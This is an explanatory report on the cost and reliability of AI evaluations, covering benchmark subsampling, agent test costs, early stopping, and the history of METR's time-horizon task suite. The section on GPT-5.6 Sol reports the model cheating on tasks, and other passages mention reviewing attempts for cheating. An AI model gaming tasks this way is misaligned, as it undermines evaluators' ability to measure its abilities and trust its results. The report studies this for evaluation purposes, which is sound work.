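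A random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average for a model that scores 70%. To match the careful selection, an evaluator would need roughly 370 random questions. Running that many is still inexpensive and requires no records of earlier models. The records are also least useful for the models evaluators most want to understand. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) finds that methods using such records depend on the new model resembling old ones, and concludes that prediction "fails just when it is most needed".

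### Whole benchmarks and rare failures

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) seems to contradict the earlier warning against dropping whole subjects. It collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering about 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Scores on five benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.6 points.

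The two findings are compatible, because a median error of 4 points is small when an evaluator wants to know roughly how good a model is but large enough to change the order of the leading models. Half of the errors were larger than that. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that their method shows which scores people can currently infer, not which benchmarks are unnecessary. A predicted score doesn't show where a model fails or whether its training data included the test. The method also needs a large collection of scores that other people have paid for.

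Rare failures are the main thing a shortened test can miss. Suppose 14 of MMLU's 14,000 questions exposed a dangerous fault and a new model failed all of them. Its full score would fall by only 0.1 points, so a shortened test could miss the fault and still report almost the right score and rank. A random sample of 100 questions would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the 14. Grouping questions by how earlier models answered them wouldn't help if those models had all answered the 14 correctly, because the 14 would look like any other easy questions.

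To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate *p*, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* independent attempts, or 3,000 for a one-in-a-thousand failure. No statistical method reduces this number unless the evaluator already has some idea of where to look.

### Agent tests

An agent works through a task in many steps, and the evaluator pays for each one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per attempt. Costs varied widely, and one run of GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants, cost as much as $2,829. Higher spending did not reliably improve results. On a test of using websites, one agent succeeded 40% of the time at a cost of $1,577, while another succeeded 42% of the time for $171.

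Shortening agent tests has saved much less than shortening question sets. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. The information a task gives about agents' ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that they solve it. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.21 at 30% and less than 0.05 at 5%. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5.

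Even when Ndzomga tested agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of their actual scores were much worse, explaining only 65% of the variation between agents, down from 90% in the easiest comparison. A shortened agent test may therefore be good enough for a leaderboard but not for deciding whether a model has passed a fixed danger threshold.

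Agent benchmarks also have few tasks that can be cut. MMLU has 14,000 questions, while the leaderboard's version of SWE-bench Verified has 50 tasks. Ndzomga's rule was unusable on SciCode because only four tasks fell within its range. The rule also discards tasks that no earlier agent has solved, and a new dangerous ability might first appear on those tasks.

Attempting every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Hugging Face argues for repeat attempts by citing a customer-service test on which an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it must succeed eight times in a row. If every task had a 60% chance of success, the rate for eight in a row would be below 2% (0.6⁸), so the agent must succeed almost every time on some tasks and fail most of the time on others. Eight attempts at those tasks add little information,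 and evaluators could spend the money on tasks where the outcome is less certain.

Newer studies suggest that evaluators can make deeper cuts if they only want a ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate that 14 tasks from each of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, compared with $47,000 for the full set, which had grown by then. They measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

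reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S*/*a* + *E*/(*na*))

*M* is the variation in ability between models. *T* is the variation that arises because particular tasks suit particular models, *S* is the corresponding variation for scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining noise. The evaluator uses *n* tasks and *a* scaffolds.

If *M* and *S* are 1, *T* is 2 and *E* is 3 (all invented values), 50 tasks with two scaffolds give a reliability of about 0.64. Ten times as many tasks raise it only to 0.66, because *S*/*a* stays the same. Using 25 tasks with four scaffolds takes the same 100 attempts as the original design but raises reliability to 0.74. In the real data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have added no more than about 0.10.

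The same reasoning favours a suite with many benchmarks and few tasks from each. For a fixed number of tasks, spreading them over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This comparison leaves out the work of setting up each extra benchmark, which was a large part of Anthropic's trouble with BIG-bench. The $8,144 design has a projected reliability of about 0.71, so the ranking of many closely matched models would still be uncertain. Hardy and colleagues also found that the benchmarks measured models' actual scores much less reliably than they ranked the models.

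Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested larger cuts after spending more than $300,000 to run eight models on 54 benchmarks. When they ranked the models on only three tasks per benchmark, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.92. The models ranged in ability from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so much of the order was probably easy to recover. The correlation fell to 0.75 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with more varied tasks, which would matter more than most benchmarks to evaluators looking for dangerous abilities.

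The team then selected 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, which cost between $4 and $293 per run. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7%. The gap is six tasks and could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also relied on the results of the $300,000 run to find suitable tasks.

### Tests that train a model

Some tests require the evaluator or the agent to train a new model, and Hugging Face found no general way to shorten them. The Well, for example, is a collection of 16 scientific datasets on subjects such as fluid flow and supernovae. To evaluate one model design, researchers train it 80 times, once with each of five settings on each dataset. Each run takes 12 hours on an advanced AI chip, so the full evaluation takes 960 hours and costs about $2,400.

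PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per evaluation. OpenAI offers a version for about $4,200 that checks the agent's code without running the experiments. The cheaper version measures less, because code that looks right may not reproduce the paper's results.

Researchers can sometimes train every possible design in advance and let later users look up the results. NAS-Bench-101, a test of methods for designing neural networks, did this with more than 100 years of computing time, spread over many specialised chips. Later comparisons then needed almost no computing. But this works only when researchers know every design a user might try, which is impossible for an agent that writes its own code.

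### Stopping early

Evaluators can start the full test and stop where further attempts would add little, instead of choosing fewer tasks in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from AISI that does this. After each batch of attempts, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a target the evaluator sets, such as 5 percentage points, or has almost stopped shrinking. It applies these rules to repeated attempts at one task and to whole groups of tasks.

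Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. However, these were question-answering and writing tests, and with ten attempts per task, there were many to cut. On an agent benchmark with 50 tasks and one attempt at each, a 97% interval is about 31 points wide when the model succeeds half the time. The precision rule would never stop such a test early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that shorter designs save fewer attempts, but that avoiding even a few very expensive ones can be worthwhile.

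Early stopping is risky when success is rare, because a run of failures can look like a precise result. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is. In a simplified version of the rule that treats all attempts alike, an evaluator who saw only failures would stop after about 70 attempts without this safeguard and about 350 with it. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once in about half of the shorter tests and 97% of the longer ones. At a success rate of 0.1%, even the longer test would usually produce no successes.

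*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cuts individual attempts short instead. In one example, an agent made the correct repair at step 23 and spent another 22 steps checking it. The team trained two programs on other agents' attempts, one to recognise likely success and the other likely failure, and ended an attempt when either program's prediction passed a set confidence level. Across three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of the steps and changed agents' success rates by one or two points on average. The method is less suitable for measuring what a much stronger model can do, because a program trained on weaker agents may end an attempt from which the stronger model would have recovered.

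Evaluators have another reason to be careful about cutting attempts short. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
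| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budget was adequate for three of the five benchmarks and far too small for the other two. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on only 12 problems. On short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

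A fixed budget can also understate progress between model generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones, which generally kept improving as the budget grew. An evaluator who kept the old budget would therefore have underestimated the newer models more than the older ones.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct, which raises scores. In half of the main experiment's attempts, the model also learned whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic for someone breaking into a computer, who can see whether an attack worked, but less so for a scientist with an open question. The results suggest that evaluators should run fewer repeat attempts when the outcome is nearly certain and spend the money saved on longer attempts at difficult tasks.

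### Paying early

Evaluators could also wait for prices to fall, though *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) argues against this. Models do better when users spend more on running them, so finding out what the newest ones can do is expensive. But the price of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so a result that costs $1,000 today might cost between about $1 and $110 in a year.

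By then, many more people could afford to use the same ability, including people who want to do harm. An expensive test today can therefore give governments and companies time to prepare. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

The range of 9 to 900 is wide, and Cottier warns that prices may not keep falling so fast. The argument is also weaker for ordinary abilities than for dangerous ones, since a company choosing a customer-service model loses little by waiting. Where the argument applies, it justifies spending a lot on the most capable models and hardest tasks, but not running every benchmark at full length.

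### Who can still pay

For a leading developer, these sums are small. Hugging Face compares evaluations costing tens of thousands of dollars with training runs costing $50 million to $100 million. University groups, journalists and some government institutes have much less to spend. The June 2026 prices in *EarlyEval* (Shi et al.) imply that one pass over five agent benchmarks, mostly in programming, cost about $2,700 to $5,700 per model. A university group could probably afford that once, but eight passes would cost roughly $22,000 to $46,000. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000.

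If outsiders cannot pay for repeat attempts, the most reliable results will come from the companies whose models are being tested. Hugging Face suggests that evaluators publish complete records of the models' attempts in a common format, so that others don't have to pay for the same runs. The EvalEval Coalition already runs a project for this. Shared records would help most with public benchmarks, because publishing attempts at private tasks could reveal the tasks to developers.

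Evaluators could also use those records to help work out how far they can cut agent tests. Researchers could choose a reduced set of tasks using only older models, then check it against the full results of newer ones. Ndzomga did something similar for rankings on eight agent benchmarks, choosing tasks from earlier agents' results. The best selection method reached a correlation of about 0.90. A fuller trial would use several scaffolds, long token budgets and eight attempts per task, and would cost at least the $320,000 that Hugging Face estimates for nine models. Besides checking the ranking, the researchers would record the error in each score and count how many of the tasks first solved by a new model were missing from the reduced set. If the reduced set preserved the ranking but missed most of those first successes, evaluators could use it for leaderboards but would still need the full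 suite to look for new dangers.

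## A large suite over two years: METR's time-horizon tasks

METR's time-horizon suite is a practical test of many of these arguments. Between March 2025 and November 2026, METR published three sets of tasks for AI agents, reported the results on one scale and openly described its difficulties. The suite had many tasks but was narrow in subject, because most of them involved software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

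METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. If so, longer tasks should be harder for them, and METR found that the time a human expert needed did strongly predict whether a model would succeed.

### From timed people to a time horizon

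METR first pays professionals to do each task and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR sets the task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The professionals start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is roughly one that a new employee could do in two hours.

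The model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The thousand or so attempts should take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review any attempt that looks like cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

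Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon. The formula has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes people, while Epoch AI has to estimate difficulty from models' scores.

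If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the model should succeed on about 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. These figures are averages over quite different tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how long people take to do the tasks, although readers often mistake it for how long a model can work alone.

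### The January 2026 revision

The first version had 170 tasks and produced a smooth trend, with the best model's time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But most of the tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer tasks as models improved.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the second version of the suite, from January 2026. METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53, so it dropped or changed 40% of the originals within a year. It usually did so because a task's description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or its scoring program had errors.

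| | March 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |

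The number of long tasks more than doubled, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26. Timing people on day-long tasks was evidently harder than writing the tasks.

The choice of tasks affected METR's results, even though human working time should be a scale that survives a change of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times GPT-4's on the old set and 59 times on the new one. All four estimates have wide margins of error, so chance may explain part of the change. METR thinks it likely that the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Any linked scale can drift in this way when its maintainers replace parts of it.

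METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a free program from the UK AI Security Institute that many evaluators use. To check whether the move changed scores, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. However, most of the changes in the table came from the new tasks and chance.

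To link the versions, METR had to run old models on the new tasks, and it did this for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available, some would have needed a different scaffold, and others were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The trend before 2023 therefore still depends on the original tasks.

### Fourteen weeks of useful life

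When METR released the revised suite, it warned that the newest models could do most of the tasks. Three weeks later it added Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in early March that the benchmark was "nearly saturated". In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and the interval was too wide to show whether Opus 4.6 had already passed 24 hours.

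By April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee was warning in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The revised suite had stopped being a reliable measure of the best models after 14 weeks.

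### Why 228 tasks gave so little information

Most of the tasks were far too easy to help measure the limit of Opus 4.6's ability. Critics of the suite counted 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and the model succeeded on them 98% of the time. As with other agent tests, the information a task provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success, so those 82 tasks provided about as much information about the model's limit as six or seven tasks near that limit would have.

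The long tasks had to do most of the work. Suppose a suite has *n* tasks near the model's limit, each counts as one independent result, and the slope *β* is known. The 95% interval then runs from the horizon divided by *F* to the horizon multiplied by *F*, where

*F* = exp(3.92 / (*β*√*n*))

With 31 tasks and a slope of 0.6, *F* is about 3.2, so an estimate of 12 hours would have an interval of roughly 4 to 39 hours. METR's actual interval was lopsided, but the ratio between its ends was similar, at about 12. Reducing *F* to 2 would take about 90 tasks near the limit.

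Repeat attempts would add little here too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

Short tasks can even distort the result. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed a very easy task, and fitting such failures requires a gently sloping curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

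### How the estimate moved with the analysis

That experiment comes from a note in which METR examined its own methods in March 2026. METR had just corrected a mistake in the curve fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons by making the curves too shallow. The correction lowered them by up to 20%. The note then tested other choices that an analyst could reasonably have made, with these results for Opus 4.6:

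| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

METR found a simpler explanation than contamination for the 40% fall on private tasks. Opus 4.6 did especially well on five public machine-learning problems from a set called RE-Bench. Most of them ask the agent to optimise something, which the model is generally good at. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Removing the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5% to 10% for most other models, so a few long tasks had an unusually large effect on the leading model's result.

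The correction for human times is much less certain. When METR compared different people's times on the same task, it found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor was four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, so the best models' horizons are probably too high. But METR could not rule out that correcting for this would leave the horizons unchanged, or that it would reduce them by 60%.

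Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

The growth rate is much steadier than the horizons themselves. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows or shrinks with task length could distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test one such error, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

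Equal steps on the chart do not always represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans take, and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters most for older models, whose horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. Across the full dataset, human time still predicted difficulty well.

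### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made the suite's estimates much more uncertain. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. The model's time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
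| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure shows how often the model does the work honestly, but the model might have succeeded if cheating had been impossible. Leaving the attempt out avoids that problem but reduces the data. METR lost all its results on several of the most informative long tasks this way, which is why the upper limit was so high. With more long tasks in the suite, the estimate would have depended less on how METR treated cheating.

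METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond others at software and research tasks, relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The suite was supposed to test that trend independently, but by June METR was using the trend to interpret one of the suite's results.

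### The argument over longer tasks

Critics and METR staff had already debated the remedy on the forum LessWrong in April. The critics argued that METR should add more long tasks, especially ones that take people between 16 hours and five days, and that it had enough money to do so. They also complained that METR did not test models in the developers' own coding scaffolds, but withdrew the complaint when others pointed out that METR had tried them and found no significant difference.

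METR staff agreed that the suite had too few long tasks and said that more were coming, but they denied that money was the main obstacle. Timing people on only some of the existing tasks had already taken several researcher-years. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours also depends on colleagues, earlier decisions or knowledge of a project. A task that leaves these out is easier to mark but less like the work it represents.

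Longer tasks are also harder to define. Their steps must depend on one another, as when each fix to a complex program reveals a new fault. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Another participant in the debate suspected that many 16-hour tasks were really two eight-hour tasks joined together.

METR had already tried an easier way to create long tasks. It worked with Epoch AI to build MirrorCode, a test in which models recreate existing programs. The original program shows what the correct behaviour is, so nobody has to devise a scoring scheme from scratch. But METR staff said that the tasks were less representative than those in the main suite, and that models seemed to have partly saturated the test while the team was still building it. In April, Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt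 a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks.

MirrorCode's team chose tasks much longer than most in METR's suite. Even so, the easier programs had lost much of their value before release, although the benchmark as a whole was still far from fully saturated in July.

### Aiming at a moving limit

Kinniment and colleagues published results from the next version of the task set, TH2, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, it includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

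Designers can use a doubling time to calculate how far ahead they should aim. If the limit doubles every *d* months and a suite takes *b* months to build, the limit on release day will be 2^(*b*/*d*) times today's. The table compares the current pace with the original seven-month trend, using a 40-hour working week.

| Months to build | Growth if the limit doubles every 3.6 months | Limit on release day | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
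|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times | 71 hours | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 127 hours | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 400 hours | 3.3 times |
| 18 | 32 times | 1,280 hours | 5.9 times |

A suite that takes a year to build therefore needs tasks about ten times longer than today's limit, or ten weeks of human work each. If its designers also want tasks at the limit a year after release, those should be about 100 times longer than today's limit, or roughly two years of work for one person.

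Human baselines on this scale would be very expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At an assumed $100 an hour, four attempts at a 400-hour task would cost $160,000. The 90 tasks needed to measure a horizon to within a factor of two would cost about $14.4 million, not including the cost of writing and testing them. Each attempt would take at least ten weeks, during which the length of tasks that models can complete would grow by more than half. METR would also have to replace anyone who gave up or failed.

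Designers can try out the tasks before models reach the limit. With a slope of 0.6, today's best models should already solve about 20% of tasks ten times longer than their horizon, or about 9% with a steeper slope of 1. Early successes would show that the tasks are possible and let designers find faults in the scoring.

The calculation assumes that the current pace continues. If progress slowed to the old seven-month pace, a suite aimed ten times ahead would be too hard on release day, but still useful. Builders can guard against this by including tasks of several lengths between one and ten weeks, but they would then need more tasks overall to have enough near the limit of what models can do at any one time.

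Nobody knows whether the relation between human time and difficulty holds for such long tasks. The 2026 suite contained none above 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might level off again, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. If it levelled off between 100 and 400 hours, a modest improvement in a model could look like two doublings of its time horizon.

### Cheaper ways to estimate task length

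METR staff said in April that they were working on methods that need fewer human baselines or none. One is to have an AI model estimate how long a task would take a person, after checking its estimates on tasks with known times. This would cost very little per task, so designers could afford hundreds of tasks near the limit.

The time horizon on WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, doubled about every five months, based on AI models' estimates of how long the tasks would take humans. This was similar to METR's trend at the time, but the horizons were almost four times as long as METR's. The tasks may suit AI models better, the estimated times may be too long, or both.

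Agreement on the growth rate is weaker support than it looks. Suppose the estimated times follow *c* × *t*^*k*, where *t* is the true time. The constant *c* multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. But if *k* is 0.8, because the AI model underestimates long tasks more than short ones, a true doubling time of 3.6 months will appear as 4.5 months. Evaluators can check *k* only against human times, which are scarcest for long tasks.

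BRIDGE, another substitute, estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours for tasks that nobody has timed. This lets evaluators reuse benchmarks that weren't built to measure time. However, the conversion fails wherever difficulty stops rising with human time. On METR's tasks, the same difficulty could correspond to anything from about 2 to 30 minutes. For tasks well beyond 30 hours, BRIDGE would have to extrapolate past the data used to set the conversion.

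Neither method can replace human baselines, but both could reduce the number that evaluators need. METR could, for example, time people on ten very long tasks, compare AI estimates with those times, and rely on AI estimates for the other 80. At four attempts each and $100 an hour, ten 400-hour baselines would cost $1.6 million, compared with $14.4 million for all 90. Evaluators could measure the estimates' errors on the ten tasks and include them in the reported interval.

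### What a different design could have changed

METR's suite could measure the best models for nearly 14 months, from March 2025 until the notice in May 2026. More than six months then passed before METR published results from new tasks. It therefore lacked a reliable measure of the best models for about a third of the whole period, close to the 40% in the earlier invented example of a large suite. METR had started work on replacements before the old tasks failed, but this did not prevent the gap.

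A smaller suite could have given nearly the same information about the leading models. Evaluators could have run only the tasks near a new model's limit and kept the short ones for older or weaker models. They could take the slope of a new model's curve from earlier results, instead of running most of the easy tasks to help estimate it. In METR's March note, a curve with one slope for all models predicted unseen results better than curves with separate slopes.

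This would have saved work on every evaluation, but the short tasks already took the least work to run and time. METR had too few long tasks with measured human times, and cutting the suite would not have added any. The case therefore gives only limited support for small suites that can be rebuilt quickly. METR could have quickly replaced a small set of one-hour coding tasks, but would have learned even less from it about models that can complete 12-hour tasks.

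The case is more encouraging for suites that replace some parts while keeping one scale. METR changed many of its tasks in January 2026 and could still chart progress back to 2019. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, a modest change compared with the uncertainty about any single model. The suite was useful for estimating roughly how quickly agents were improving, even while the latest horizons were very uncertain, but not for deciding whether a particular model could do a week's work.

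This history offers little evidence on whether a broad suite is worth building, because METR's original suite was not broad. When METR tried the same method on video understanding, the time humans took on a task poorly predicted whether models succeeded, so more subjects would not have fitted easily on the scale. However, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. One of the open-ended tasks in METR's November update asked models to design evaluations. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

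## How fast people and AI systems can build and repair tests

METR had no reliable measure of the best models for more than six months, largely because complex tasks take so long to replace. If evaluators could rebuild complex tests in days, much of the case for simple ones would disappear. In the earlier invented example, the large suite took 12 months to rebuild and was out of use 40% of the time, compared with 11% for the small one. Cutting the large suite's rebuild time to about two and a quarter months would also reduce the time it was out of use to 11%.

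Once a hard task is written, somebody still has to make it run, write a grader for it and check that both work. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of the hardest software tasks it had, to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The tasks did not provide one, and METR said it would need more tasks that were both hard and "production-ready".

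Making suites cheaper to build would also not remove the cost of upkeep. If automation cut the build cost of both suites in the example by 90%, the small one would cost $1,500 a month and the large one about $4,700, of which $3,000 would be upkeep.

### Keeping 70 benchmarks in working order

Inspect Evals is a free collection of benchmarks for Inspect, AISI's testing software. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining the collection, which held more than 70 benchmarks by the end of that period. Other researchers had already written the tasks, so the paper shows how much work remains after the tasks are written.

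The maintainers first choose which benchmarks to add from a list of candidates. They estimate how hard each would be to implement and give some priority to abilities that the collection covers poorly. They prefer agent tasks to simple questions, and they look for tests from credible sources that distinguish between the leading models and have published results to compare against. They also prefer tests that other researchers have cited, but citations take time to accumulate, so a benchmark that stays useful for only a few months may lose much of its value before it qualifies.

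Volunteers then do much of the programming, working for five weeks in groups of five to ten engineers with one manager. They spend the first week learning the system, then write a plan for the benchmark's scope, scoring and checks. The manager and another volunteer review the plan, and later the code. Volunteers also work in pairs to test each other's versions on part of the data. Automatic tests catch some programming errors, but people still read records of the attempts to confirm that a leading model or a human can complete the tasks. This also reveals broken tools and cheating.

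Finally, they run leading models on part of the benchmark and compare the scores with published ones. They must investigate any difference of more than 5%. Abbas and colleagues call such differences "fairly common", because benchmark authors often leave out details such as the exact model version or the setting that controls how random its answers are.

Some of these investigations are probably into differences caused by chance. To save money, volunteers often test only 10% to 20% of the tasks or spend at most $100. If a model's true score is 70%, its score on a perfect copy of the benchmark would differ from the published score by more than 5 percentage points about 27% of the time with a sample of 100 questions, but 3% of the time with 400. The problem is worse for agent tests. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, $100 pays for 54 attempts, and the scores would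 differ by more than 5 points nearly half the time, even with a perfect copy, if the model's true score were 50%.

A simple test is easier to maintain in this respect because evaluators can use a large sample and have fewer tools to check. But an unpublished setting can change the score on a multiple-choice test too. The maintainers also have to repeat their manual tests whenever someone updates a benchmark's code, and in 2025 they hoped to automate this.

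AI agents could now do much of the programming and read the records of attempts. They can't look up a setting that nobody published, but they could try likely combinations until the scores match, which would take more runs.

Sharing one maintained copy saves other evaluators from repeating this work and from repairing the same benchmark in different ways. But it also spreads any mistake to everyone who uses the copy, as Abbas and colleagues warn.

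### Faults that users found later

Careful upkeep does not help much if the original test is faulty. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. This is probably because some customers ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so leaving the bookings alone gives the right result. An agent that scored 60% might therefore have completed only about 35% of the tasks that required action.

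A simpler format would not have prevented this, since guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Anyone can work out that score from the number of options, but on τ-bench somebody had to think of running an agent that does nothing. That check takes almost no effort, so designers of complex tests could run it before release.

When the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team analysed its records, it also found that test data had leaked into one of its scaffolds for τ-bench. The team removed that scaffold in December 2025. Short question sets without a scaffold can have a similar problem if the worked examples in the prompt include a test question. Someone reading a one-page prompt would probably notice this, but a leak in an agent's scaffold can stay hidden among thousands of lines of code and records.

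Simpler tests would have avoided most of the errors in the software environments. These errors occurred in about 40% of runs on AssistantBench, which tests web research, and CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results. A question with an answer key doesn't require a website to load or software to be installed. But people who reproduce research also struggle with missing software, so a test without this difficulty would measure something easier. Evaluators have to separate obstacles that belong to the task from faults in their own test setup, usually by reading the records of the runs. According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard's team has paused tests of new models while it works on reliability.

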